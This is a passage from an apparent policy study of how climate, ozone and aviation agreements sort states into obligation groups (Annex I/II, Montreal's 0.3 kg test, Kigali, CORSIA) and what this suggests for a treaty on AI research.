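Turkey was a fairly poor member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states that it had joined in 1961. Because of this membership, the drafters put it in both Annex I and Annex II, which would have obliged it to help finance some countries richer than itself. Turkey refused to join the convention on those terms. After failing to get off both lists, it asked to leave only Annex II, and governments agreed in Marrakesh in 2001. According to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to the list in Annex II*, the change followed the convention's procedure for annexes, so countries did not have to ratify it. It took effect in June 2002, and Turkey joined the convention in 2004.

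The Marrakesh decision also invited parties to recognise Turkey's "special circumstances", which placed it in a different situation from other Annex I states. Governments did not agree on what those circumstances entitled it to. Turkey joined Kyoto in 2009 without a target and spent years seeking access to the climate funds that serve developing countries. In 2018 it asked to leave Annex I as well, without success. When it ratified the Paris Agreement in 2021, it declared that it would carry out the agreement as a developing country, although it is still in Annex I.

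**Kazakhstan** was not on the 1992 list, unlike Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, but it wanted an emissions target. A limit close to its Soviet-era emissions could have given it, like Russia, a surplus to sell. In 1998 it proposed taking a target, and Castro and colleagues report that other developing countries fiercely opposed the idea because they feared a precedent. In 2000 Kazakhstan used Article 4.2(g), which it could do without anyone's permission.

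This gave Kazakhstan two statuses. It remained outside Annex I under the convention, but Kyoto's definition of an Annex I party includes any state that has used the opt-in, so Kazakhstan became an Annex I party under the protocol when it ratified in 2009. It still had no emissions target in Annex B. Only an amendment could add a target, and the first commitment period ended before Kazakhstan had one.

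Belarus was in Annex I from the start, but it received no target at Kyoto because it did not join the convention until 2000. Widener Law's *Proposed Amendment to Kyoto Protocol Annex B* records that Belarus proposed a target in March 2006 and that the parties adopted it in Nairobi that November. UNFCCC's *Amendment to Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) sets the limit at 92 percent of base-year emissions, the same as for most of western Europe.

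The Belarus amendment never entered into force. United Nations records show 30 acceptances, about a fifth of the number required. UK Parliament's *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* lists China, India, Mexico and Russia among the states that accepted, but only two members of the European Union, France and the Czech Republic. China accepted in July 2010, halfway through the target's five-year period. Hostility from developing countries therefore can't explain the failure. Many governments probably had little reason to spend parliamentary time on Belarus. Others may have disliked the target. Belarusian emissions had fallen by more than a third since 1990, so a limit of 92 percent of the 1990 level would have created more surplus allowances without requiring any cut.

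Argentina offered to limit its emissions but wanted to remain in the developing group. It announced the plan in 1998, while hosting the climate conference in Buenos Aires, and in 1999 it proposed a ceiling that would rise with the square root of its economic output. If the economy grew by 21%, permitted emissions would grow by 10%. The formula addressed the common fear that a fixed cap would restrict growth.

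No treaty provision fitted Argentina's offer to set its own target, and the offer never took legal form. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, write that Argentina could have set a target only by joining Annex I, which might have affected its development aid and pressured other developing countries to follow. Article 4.2(g) did offer an opt-in, but its 1990 baseline was a poor fit for a growing economy.

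Malta's move into Annex I took effect in October 2010 and Cyprus's in January 2013. Castro and colleagues wrote in a January 2012 working paper that no country had ever moved between the groups, but Malta already had. The moves were easy because they changed very little. Both countries had joined the European Union in 2004 and already had climate obligations under its laws. The earlier additions to Annex I, made in 1997, were Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Slovenia and the two successors of Czechoslovakia. India and Brazil had no reason to see any of these small European states as a precedent.

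*The road less travelled* (Depledge, 2009) draws mainly on the cases of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey, and attributes the mixed record to onerous procedures, contentious politics and concerns about environmental integrity. Depledge argues that governments should relax the procedure for joining Annex B despite the environmental concerns, because new participants could help narrow the divide between the groups. Her proposal would have helped Belarus and perhaps Kazakhstan, but it would not have addressed the larger problem that the states whose emissions mattered most had not asked to change groups.

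In the Doha Amendment of 2012, governments made it easier for a state that already has a target to tighten it. The change takes effect unless more than three-quarters of the parties voting object. They did not extend this default to states seeking a first target. In a treaty on AI research, the choice of default could decide whether a duty reaches a new state in time, since a rule that waits for 140 ratifications would be too slow.

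### Why richer states stayed outside Annex I

Annex I included the states that were OECD members in 1992, but joining the OECD later did not put a state on the list. Mexico joined in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, followed by Chile, Israel, Colombia and Costa Rica. All six remain outside Annex I.

By 2007, Annex I and non-Annex I countries overlapped widely in income and emissions. In data that Castro and colleagues compiled for that year, income per person, adjusted for differences in prices, ranged from $6,830 in Ukraine to $107,549 in Liechtenstein within Annex I, and from $280 in Liberia to $78,851 in Qatar outside it. Average carbon dioxide emissions per person were 9.9 tonnes in Annex I and 3.9 tonnes outside it, but a non-Annex I state had the highest figure in the data set, 76.8 tonnes.

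States were clearly better off outside Annex I. A non-Annex I state had no Kyoto limits and no duty to pay climate finance, and it could host projects that earned emission credits for sale to Annex I countries. To join Annex I, its government would have had to give all this up voluntarily and annoy its negotiating partners.

**South Korea** shows that a state can change its behaviour without changing group. Although it had no obligation to adopt climate policies, it pledged in 2009 to keep its 2020 emissions 30% below their projected level, and it opened a national emissions trading scheme in 2015. The pledge was not binding, and the country missed it. South Korea also negotiates alongside Mexico, Switzerland and Liechtenstein in the Environmental Integrity Group, which Castro and colleagues describe as the only coalition bridging the two groups.

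**Singapore** defends its status as a developing country by citing its size and geography. It produces only about 0.1% of world emissions and has little room for wind farms and no rivers suitable for hydropower. These are good reasons for a lenient emissions target, but they have no bearing on whether one of the world's richest countries can afford to contribute climate finance.

**The Gulf states** have high incomes and some of the highest emissions per person in the world. They argue that their wealth depends on selling fuels that climate policy is meant to displace, and Article 4.8 of the convention names economies dependent on fossil fuels among those with special needs. Saudi Arabia has gone further and sought to have compensation for the effects of climate policy counted as climate adaptation aid. According to Castro and colleagues, most other developing countries do not share that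 position.

China matters most in the dispute because its emissions are so large that its classification affects whether any climate agreement can work. China also has a much stronger case for lighter duties than Qatar or Singapore.

### How China's rank changes with the measure

Both sides can find support in the convention's preamble (United Nations, 1992). In it, governments noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of "historical and current" emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low, and that those countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs. Developed countries taken together still account for the largest share of historical emissions, but no longer of current emissions.

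The table compares China with the United States and the European Union. The annual figures cover all greenhouse gases in 2024 and come from the European Commission's emissions database. The cumulative figures are estimates by Carbon Brief, a climate news site, of carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2023, including those from land-use change. The income figures are for 2024 and come from the World Bank. All figures are rounded.

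| Measure | China | United States | European Union | China's rank of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions, billion tonnes | 15.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1st |
| Annual emissions per person, tonnes | 11 | 17 | 7 | 2nd |
| Cumulative CO2, billion tonnes | 312 | 532 | 303 | 2nd |
| Cumulative CO2 per current resident, tonnes | 220 | 1,600 | 680 | 3rd |
| Economic output per person, dollars | 13,000 | 86,000 | 43,000 | 3rd |

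American and European negotiators emphasise annual totals because a tonne of emissions causes the same warming whoever emits it. China now emits more than the United States, the European Union and India combined, and warming can't be stopped unless Chinese emissions fall. That is a strong case for a Chinese limit of some kind, but a country's total also reflects its population. If China split into four equal countries, each would emit less than the United States, even though their combined emissions would be the same as before.

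China and India prefer to compare countries by emissions per person and by cumulative emissions. The per-person measure is based on the idea that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, wherever they live, and the cumulative measure reflects historical responsibility. The per-person argument is now weaker against Europe, whose residents emit less on average than China's, but it still holds against the United States.

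The cumulative ranking depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 1850 includes emissions from long before governments understood the damage, and puts the United States 220 billion tonnes ahead of China. China would take about thirty years to close that gap if it kept emitting roughly 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the United States roughly 5 billion. But China has already emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the United States if the count starts in 1990, when the first report of the UN's climate panel made it hard for governments to claim ignorance.

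Income is the clearest measure of ability to pay, and it places China far below the other two. In 2024 China's average income was just under the World Bank's high-income threshold, so it will probably cross it soon. Average income can also understate what a government can do. A state with 1.4 billion middle-income residents can build high-speed railways and aircraft carriers and spend large sums abroad.

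By these figures, China fits neither of the convention's two groups well. A treaty with only two groups must treat it either like the United States, despite a sevenfold difference in cumulative emissions per resident, or like Malawi. A sliding scale would handle China better, but negotiators would have to agree on which measure to use, and each government would know in advance how each measure would rank it. The same dispute could arise over AI research. A government whose companies have AI lead much of the work but see only modest gains in speed will prefer a trigger based on speed.

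### Whether the list itself hardened positions

Countries inside and outside Annex I would have disagreed about emissions even without the list, so it is hard to tell how much of the conflict came from the list and how much from the differences in wealth and history that it roughly followed. Castro and her colleagues tried twice to separate these causes, both times using the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, in which IISD reports daily which delegations spoke and whom they supported or opposed.

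The earlier study covers about 90 days of talks between the Bali conference of December 2007 and the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. Castro and colleagues counted how often each of 173 countries and coalitions spoke in support of nine prominent parties, including the European Union, Russia, China and the Alliance of Small Island States. They divided each count by the number of times the supported party had spoken, because a delegation that speaks more often gives others more chances to agree with it. They then tested whether Annex I membership predicted support after allowing for income, emissions, population, political freedom and other characteristics.

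Annex I membership affected support for seven of the nine countries and coalitions, in the expected direction. Members supported the European Union and Russia more often than similar countries outside the group, and supported China, India and the vulnerable states' coalitions less often. The largest effect was on support for Russia, at about four percentage points. The effects for the United States and Saudi Arabia were not statistically significant.

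A regression like this can mislead if few countries in the two groups resemble each other. The researchers therefore also matched each Annex I country with the five countries outside the list that were most similar on selected characteristics. They still found some effect for five of the nine. But this comparison used about 40 countries and coalitions, of which only seven or eight were in Annex I. Annex I states with incomes close to those of developing countries are mostly in eastern Europe, so part of the strong result for Russia may reflect old ties with its neighbours. The matching also left out how often a country spoke, which strongly predicted support in the regressions.

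The published version, *Constructed peer groups and path dependence in international organizations* (2014), keeps the main conclusion that the split influenced behaviour and amplified the divide. The working paper found no evidence that the consequences had been disastrous, and it could not determine why the groups behaved as they did. Members might have been protecting privileges, grown closer through years of meeting as a group, or reached fixed positions within the group before the full talks began.

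Castro and Kammerer tried to answer that question with a much larger data set of 62,097 interactions from 1995 to 2013. Coders labelled each one as cooperation or conflict. In November 1999, for example, the European Union suggested that more countries should help limit emissions after Kyoto's first period, and China and India replied that Annex I had the main responsibility. The coders recorded this exchange as two conflicts with the European Union and one act of cooperation between China and India.

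About five in six interactions were cooperative. When two countries belonged to the same group, the predicted probability of cooperation was 7 to 27 percent higher, depending on the group and the topic. The model controlled for trade, aid, region, shared coalitions and a country's record of earlier agreements and disputes, so existing ties alone do not explain the difference.

To test for material incentives, the researchers compared talks about cutting emissions (mitigation) with talks about everything else. If states outside Annex I were defending their exemption, they should have cooperated with each other most in mitigation talks, and they did. The model's coefficients imply that the odds of two non-Annex I states cooperating rather than clashing were about three times as high on mitigation as on other topics (*e*^(1.631 − 0.533) ≈ 3.0). For two states from different groups, the odds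 were about 41% lower on mitigation (*e*^−0.533 ≈ 0.59). Pairs of Annex I states behaved much the same on both kinds of topic, perhaps because the European Union wanted binding targets and the United States did not.

Castro and Kammerer found no long-term increase in cooperation within each group, though there should have been one if delegates had gradually come to identify with their group. Both cooperation and conflict rose in busy years, such as 2005 and 2009–2010, and then fell again.

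This is decent evidence that incentives mattered more than growing loyalty, but it doesn't rule out an older loyalty. The Group of 77 dates from 1964, and its members are nearly the same countries as the non-Annex I group. Loyalty that was already strong in 1995 would raise cooperation throughout the period without producing a trend. When the researchers counted shared membership of the Group of 77 as a coalition tie, the effect of the annexes remained but was weaker.

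The mitigation result has a similar weakness. Developing countries opposed emission limits at Berlin in 1995, before Kyoto had turned the annexes into a division between states with binding limits and states without. Their shared opposition to limits could explain why they agreed on mitigation even if the list had no effect. The best reply is that the group is diverse. Qatar and Bangladesh have very different interests in emissions policy, but both gained from keeping the exemption. Nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without the annexes, so the exact size of the list's effect will remain uncertain.

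If incentives are the main cause, the remedy is to use automatic graduation rules or attach privileges to a country's characteristics instead of its name, as the researchers suggested in 2012. If loyalty had been the cause, they would have put more weight on open meetings and on mixed coalitions like the Environmental Integrity Group. The later findings favour the first remedy, so Castro and Kammerer prefer clear criteria and transparent graduation to rigid lists. In an AI treaty, exempted states would have less to defend if their exemption had a known end. A state exempted by name could be expected to treat any attempt to add a similar state to those with obligations as a threat, as developing countries did with Kazakhstan.

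### Who should pay

Since 1992, Annex II has shrunk by one state, Turkey, to 23 countries and the European Union. Newly rich countries in Asia, the Gulf and eastern Europe have no duty under the convention to pay for climate action elsewhere. As climate finance grew, this exemption became the main point of dispute.

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, a level they reached two years late. The parties met in Baku in November 2024 to agree on a new target. Developing countries wanted about $1.3 trillion a year, while developed countries wanted more countries to pay, chiefly China and the Gulf states.

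Switzerland had proposed criteria a few months earlier. One test would have covered the ten largest current emitters of carbon dioxide, provided that their income per person exceeded about $22,000 after adjusting for prices. On 2023 figures, this would have added China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea to the payers, while the income floor would have excluded India and Indonesia. Another test, aimed at rich states with smaller total emissions, required cumulative emissions of at least 250 tonnes per person and an income above about $40,000 per person. It would have covered several of the smaller Gulf monarchies. Canada proposed a similar pair of tests with different figures.

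These criteria usefully combined both grounds of CBDR, since a country had to be a heavy emitter and have an income above a threshold. The governments that chose them could also see which countries each cutoff would include. The adjustment for prices mattered especially, because China's unadjusted income would have fallen well short of the Swiss threshold. Adjusting nearly doubles China's income per person, from roughly $13,000 to more than $22,000, because goods and services are cheaper there. That is appropriate when comparing living standards, but a dollar that China sends to Kenya buys no more than a dollar from Canada.

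Developing countries opposed any change to who had to pay. They pointed out that the convention and the Paris Agreement assign this duty to developed countries, and they suspected that those countries would use new contributors as an excuse to give less. Developed countries reasonably answered that a list drawn up in 1992 required Portugal to pay but not Singapore or Qatar.

The final text set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 for developing countries, "with developed country Parties taking the lead". It encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily too, including through cooperation among themselves. Under the text, such contributions would not affect any country's status as a developing country or a recipient. The parties also set the $1.3 trillion as a wider aim for all public and private sources. Immediately after the conference president declared the text adopted,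 India objected that the outcome was far too small.

An accounting change blurred the distinction between payers and recipients without reclassifying any country. Governments may count all the climate finance that development banks provide towards the $300 billion, whereas they previously counted only the share attributable to developed countries. Because China is a large shareholder in several of these banks, its capital can help to meet the goal even though it has accepted no obligation.

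China also spends money directly. At Baku, its vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, said the country had provided and mobilised more than 177 billion yuan for climate projects in other developing countries since 2016. That is about $24 billion over some eight years, or roughly $3 billion a year, equal to 1% of the new goal. The announcement was useful because China had rarely given a total for this spending. But other governments cannot easily check the figure, since voluntary payers do not have to report under the same rules as developed countries. This may be a bigger practical drawback of the voluntary wording than the amount paid. Voluntary payers can also stop paying without breaching an obligation.

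The legal duty does not guarantee payment either. The United States, the largest economy in Annex II, left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so the remaining developed countries must cover its share or miss the goal.

### China's statement at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no equivalent of Annex I. Its members decide for themselves whether to declare developing-country status, which lets them claim "special and differential treatment", such as longer deadlines or higher ceilings on farm subsidies. Castro and colleagues note that the WTO's categories also became rigid, and that members came to treat them as negotiating goals in themselves. Self-declaration evidently does not solve the problem when the label brings benefits and no other member can remove it.

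In 2019 the United States proposed that a member should lose this treatment in future negotiations if it belonged to the OECD or the G20 group of large economies, had a high income by the World Bank's definition, or accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods. China met two of these four tests. China and India responded with per-person figures, as they do in climate talks, and the members never adopted the proposal. But Brazil, Singapore and South Korea each promised that year, under some pressure from Washington, not to seek such treatment in future negotiations.

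China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced in New York that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Chinese officials said that China was still a developing country and would keep its existing rights. China gave up little immediately, because it had already forgone much of the usual treatment when it joined in 2001. For example, it had accepted a ceiling on certain farm subsidies of 8.5% of the value of production, between the 5% for developed members and the 10% for developing ones. China also waited six years after the American proposal to make the announcement, until a time when it wanted to present itself as a defender of the trading system.

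The statement still showed that China would separate the label of developing country from its benefits. China had resisted for decades any suggestion that it was a developed country, but it could choose to give up future concessions while keeping its status. The wording at Baku allowed something similar for climate finance. South Korea's emissions trading scheme and Argentina's failed offer also showed states prepared to do more as long as they did not have to change groups.

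China made this promise unilaterally, it covers only new negotiations, and other members have no clear remedy if a later government reverses it. An AI treaty would need a firmer commitment from a state close to the front of the field. Its drafters could get further by tying duties to the number of advanced AI chips in a country or the measured level of automation in its research, and leaving the word "developed" out of the text. China could then accept a leader's duties in AI without conceding anything about its status in climate or trade.

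## Sorting states by a measured number: ozone, HFCs and aviation

The Montreal Protocol sorted states by a measured number in 1987, five years before the climate convention sorted them by name. The protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It gave a later deadline to developing countries that used little of these chemicals. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), also gives developing countries later deadlines. That same year, governments adopted a test that sorts states by air traffic for CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines pay to offset part of their emissions.

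### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3 kg test

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* lets a developing country delay the protocol's controls for ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the main CFCs and of halons, the gases in many older fire extinguishers. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the harm it does to ozone.

In 1986, Americans used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person, while people in China and India used very little. If China and India had reached 0.3 kg per person with their 1986 populations, they would have consumed roughly 560,000 tonnes a year, about half of world consumption that year. The threshold therefore left poor states a great deal of room to increase their use, but a state in the delayed group could not exceed 0.3 kg per person during the delay.

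The 0.3 kg threshold only partly determined which states got the delay. Like the climate convention, the protocol does not define a developing country, so the parties drew up a list in 1989. The threshold could only exclude states on that list. Turkey counts as a developing country under the protocol, although it is in Annex I of the climate convention. South Korea was above the threshold around 1990 and qualified after its consumption fell. States could qualify this way until 1 January 1999, which gave those just above the threshold a reason to cut consumption early.

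No state has left the delayed group because it became rich, and Singapore, Qatar and South Korea are still in it. Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus and Romania asked to leave between 2000 and 2007, when they were joining the European Union. South Africa joined the group in 1997, after it had already met the rich states' deadline for ending CFC use. The other parties accepted it as a developing country on the understanding that it would not ask for money for cuts it had already made.

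States had more influence over the base years than over the 0.3 kg. Article 2.6 of the *Montreal Protocol* let a government add the output of certain factories to its 1986 production if the factories were finished by the end of 1990 and national consumption stayed at or below 0.5 kg per person. This suited the Soviet Union, which had already written new plants into its five-year plan. For developing countries, the starting point for later cuts was their average consumption in 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if that was lower. Those years were still far off in 1987, so a state that used more CFCs in the meantime would get a larger allowance. In 2007 governments again chose future base years, setting developing countries' limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an early substitute for CFCs, according to consumption in 2009 and 2010. Consumption was rising anyway as more people bought air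 conditioners, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was intended to raise the limits.

The delay also grew from ten years to fourteen. In 1990 the parties set a deadline of 2000 for rich states to end CFC use, and developing countries had until 2010. The rich states later brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

### Trade bans and the Multilateral Fund

A delay gives a state little reason to join if it can stay out and have no deadline. The protocol's drafters therefore restricted trade with states outside the treaty. Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing CFCs from those states in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state that stayed out could escape the bans only by showing that it met the controls anyway. Kyoto had no such rule, and the carbon emitted in making its members' imports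 from uncommitted states rose. For AI, the closest equivalent would probably be a ban on selling advanced chips to states that stay outside the treaty.

Many developing countries joined on these terms, and Mexico was the first state to ratify. China and India did not join. They were building refrigerator industries around CFCs and wanted rich states to pay for the switch to substitutes and share the technology.

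In London in June 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries face in meeting the controls. Developed states contribute roughly in proportion to their UN dues. The two groups have the same number of seats on the fund's executive committee, so donors cannot decide alone how to spend the money. The first budget was $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

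Money continued to matter after they joined. In 1999 the committee approved $150 million for China and $82 million for India to close their CFC production in stages, and paid in instalments as auditors confirmed the cuts.

The parties also wrote the bargain into Article 5. As in the climate convention, developing countries' ability to carry out their duties depends on whether the promised help arrives. But under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that has taken "all practicable steps" and still cannot comply because of inadequate help may notify the secretariat. The other parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. This gives a government with a real complaint an alternative to ignoring the treaty, while the review by the other parties means that weak complaints have to be defended in front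 of them.

### Whether cheap substitutes explain Montreal's success

The Montreal Protocol has ended almost all production of the chemicals it controls, and every UN member has ratified it. One common view is that differentiation contributed little to this success. Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could also make the substitutes, often at a better profit. In its analysis, the American government found that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

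The history of the deadlines supports this view. In 1987, rich states agreed only to halve their CFC use. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. The rules for developing countries changed much less in those years, so differentiation can't explain why rich states moved so quickly. Over the same period, companies were finding substitutes faster than anyone had expected.

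The promise of money helps to explain why China and India joined. A substitute that was cheap for DuPont was expensive for a factory in Tianjin that lacked both the patent and the capital to replace its equipment. The two governments had asked for money, and they joined within two years of being promised it. The trade bans were taking effect in the same period, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more. However, the bans alone had not brought in either state before 1990, and if the two had stayed out, they could have replaced half of the world's former CFC use.

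The two explanations also depend on each other, because cheap substitutes made the fund affordable. Its budget for 2024–26 is $965 million, or about $320 million a year. The climate finance goal that governments agreed in Baku is more than 900 times that annual amount. Montreal's differentiation cost donors little, and there is no reason to think they would have been as generous if the cost had been as high as that of replacing coal.

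Another advantage of the Montreal Protocol was that outsiders could check compliance by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned CFCs were rising again, and measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. AI research, like the CFC industry, has few important companies. But automated research leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere, and a laboratory that has to slow it down has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

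### Kigali: four schedules for HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. A briefing from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat puts HFC emissions in 2020 at the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and projects that they would reach 4.26 billion by 2050 without the Kigali Amendment.

Governments adopted the amendment in October 2016. They kept the protocol's division between developed and developing countries and split each group in two. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* gives the four schedules.

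| Group | Baseline | Freeze | First cut | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | Average HFCs in 2011–13, plus 15% of HCFC baseline | None | 10% in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Average HFCs in 2011–13, plus 25% of HCFC baseline | None | 5% in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Developing countries, Group 1 (including China) | Average HFCs in 2020–22, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2024 | 10% in 2029 | 80% in 2045 |
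| Developing countries, Group 2 (India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies) | Average HFCs in 2024–26, plus 65% of HCFC baseline | 2028 | 10% in 2032 | 85% in 2047 |

The HCFC share of the baseline lets states replace HCFCs, which they are also phasing out, with HFCs, and this allowance can be generous. Suppose a Group 1 state used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–22 and has an HCFC baseline of 40 units. Its baseline is 100 + 0.65 × 40, or 126 units. After the 10% cut in 2029, it can still use 113 units. It doesn't have to use less than it did in 2020–22 until 2035, when the limit falls to 88 units.

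The amendment allows the parties to give a developing country the later schedule, and they named the ten states of Group 2 in a separate decision rather than applying a numerical threshold. India had proposed in 2015 that developing countries should freeze their HFC use only in 2031. It argued that most Indians did not yet have air conditioning and that the replacements were expensive and often under patent. The Gulf states argued that the replacements had not been proven in extreme heat. Most other developing countries, including China, were willing to accept an earlier freeze, and donors had offered about $80 million to those that did. The compromise gave India and its allies four more years before the freeze but required a slightly deeper final cut.

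The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes Group 2 as having "unique circumstances". Heat alone does not explain who is in the group, and India's place in it owes more to its weight in the negotiations than to its climate. At Kigali the parties also agreed on an exemption for certain air-conditioning equipment in very hot countries. To qualify, a country must have an average of at least two months a year, over ten years, in which the monthly average of daily peak temperatures is above 35°C. The list attached to the decision names 34 countries. Nine of them are members of Group 2, but India is not on the list. Egypt, Nigeria and many others on it accepted the earlier schedule.

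The split was still useful because it separated China from India. According to IGSD (2016), a Washington institute that campaigns for fast action on HFCs, China was the largest producer of these gases and joined more than 100 other states in the earlier group. A single schedule for all developing countries would probably have been as slow as India's. The groups also need no graduation rule, since each has its own dates for nearly the same final cut. A state that ratifies late gets no extra time. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan joined only in 2025, but they have the same schedule as the rest of Group 2 (IIR, *Looking back on 2025*).

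The reason for waiting was partly economic. IGSD expected early cuts by rich states to lower the price of substitutes before developing countries needed them. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, notes that India starts its cuts only after developed countries are due to have made a 70% reduction. Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* that a faster schedule would now be cheaper for both developing countries and the fund's donors. If they are right, a long delay no longer benefits the states that bargained for it.

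In AI, the treaty would become harder to sustain over time. A follower that waits while the leader goes first learns from the leader's published methods and trains on cheaper chips, so automating its own research becomes easier every month. Its duty to hold back therefore requires it to give up more and more.

Kigali also gave states and companies a reason to increase their baselines, since both baseline periods for developing countries came after the agreement. Chinese producers expanded and sold HFCs at very low prices in 2020–22 because they expected the government to divide the national quota based on their output in those years. They were competing with one another for shares, but the extra output could also have raised China's baseline. Group 2's baseline period ends this year.

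### CORSIA's traffic test

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body, runs CORSIA, which covers carbon dioxide from international flights. When total emissions on the covered routes exceed a baseline, airlines must buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere. States took part voluntarily from 2021 to 2026. From 2027, whether a state must take part depends on its airlines' international traffic in 2018.

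The unit is the revenue tonne-kilometre, one tonne of paying passengers or cargo flown one kilometre. According to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026), a state meets the test if its share of the world total is above 0.5%, or if it is one of the largest states that together account for 90% of traffic. ICAO identifies this second group by adding up states' shares from the largest down. If the biggest states held 85% and the next ones had 0.45% each, another twelve would qualify, although each is below 0.5%. Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

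The test does not depend on whether a state is developed. It covers Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have no duties under Annex I but have some of the world's largest international airlines. The data year is fixed at 2018, so states do not graduate into the obligation as their traffic grows, and a state whose airlines have tripled in size since then can still stay out.

Most of the growth in membership came from volunteers. ICAO counts 134 participating states for 2027, up from 88 in 2021 and around 130 in 2026. The test has therefore added few states, but some of them are very large. Kyoto's negotiators deleted an article that would have let states volunteer for limits, but volunteering caused little trouble in aviation, partly because the duty applies to routes. A flight counts only if the states at both ends participate, so every airline on a route has the same obligation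 whatever its nationality, and a state that volunteers does not put its own carriers at a disadvantage against foreign ones on that route.

The duty is also cheap. Each year ICAO calculates a growth factor for the whole sector, (*E* − *B*)/*E*, where *E* is total emissions on covered routes and *B* is the baseline. GreenAir News gives the 2024 baseline as about 306 million tonnes. If emissions were 360 million tonnes, the factor would be 15%, and each airline would have to offset 15% of its own covered emissions. According to *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026), a Reuters report, credits sell for about $12 to $13 a tonne. At $13, the cost would be about $2 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, or $6 for each tonne of jet fuel, which normally costs several hundred dollars. According to the same report, available credits would meet at most a quarter of the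 demand from 2024–26, so the price may rise sharply. But states had little reason to dispute the traffic test while the scheme cost so little.

The choice of baseline affected how soon airlines would owe offsets. In 2016, governments chose the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. Then the pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft. If emissions in 2020 were 60% below those of 2019, the average would be 70% of the 2019 level, and airlines would have owed offsets much sooner. Airlines asked for relief, and ICAO's council switched to 2019 alone for the three-year pilot phase. Emissions stayed below that level, so airlines owed nothing for those years. In October 2022, ICAO set the baseline at 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024 on. This was stricter than the baseline governments had expected in 2016, and Climate Focus (2026), a consultancy, calls it a tightening compared with the original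 design. But it was a concession to airlines compared with what the original formula would have produced after the pandemic.

### China, India and Russia from 2027

**India** stayed out of the voluntary phases to give its airlines time to grow. Financial Express' *India's airlines face new carbon-credit rules in 2027* reports that India is on ICAO's list for 2027 and that the government is preparing to apply the rules. Its airlines are less willing. *Indian airlines fear CORSIA's financial impact may clip their wings* (Patel, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the head of SpiceJet, an Indian carrier, called the targets unfair to developing countries because they hold a growing industry to its size in 2020. This complaint is weaker than it sounds because, through 2032, an airline's obligation depends on the growth of the whole sector, so a carrier that doubles in size offsets the same percentage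 of its emissions as one that has not grown. An airline's own growth counts only from 2033, with a weight of 15%.

**China** told the United States in September 2016 that it expected to be an early participant, then stayed out of both voluntary phases. *中国民航2027年入CORSIA 推动SAF与碳信用双爆发* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that China's aviation regulator has now confirmed participation for 2027 to 2029, on all routes between China and other participating states. The regulator says China is taking part on its own terms and in an orderly way. China also requires its airlines to use offsets that its government recognises. Its new plan for green aviation still invokes common but differentiated responsibilities, according to 第一财经's *《民航绿色发展“十五五”实施方案》印发* (2026).

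China's share of traffic is far above 0.5%, so ICAO's rules require it to participate until 2035, whatever it decides for the years after 2029. By presenting participation as its own choice for three years, the government avoids conceding that a formula can bind it. The practical result is the same for now, but the difference would matter if credits became expensive and China declined to continue, because ICAO relies on national governments to enforce the scheme and cannot fine an airline itself.

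**Russia** also stayed out of the voluntary phases. Its airlines carried well over 0.5% of international traffic in 2018, so it meets the test too. Since 2022, sanctions and closed airspace have cut most of its routes to Europe and North America, but it still meets the test because the data year is fixed. Its flights to Turkey, the Gulf and China could still create a duty to buy credits, though it is much less certain that Russia will make its airlines buy them.

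ICAO could apply a test like this because states had reported tonne-kilometres for decades before any obligation depended on them. It also arranged for 16 states to train officials in other states, and in 2025 governments reported 99% of the previous year's global emissions from international aviation. Governments have no comparable record for AI research.

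## The Paris Agreement: pledges that each state sets for itself

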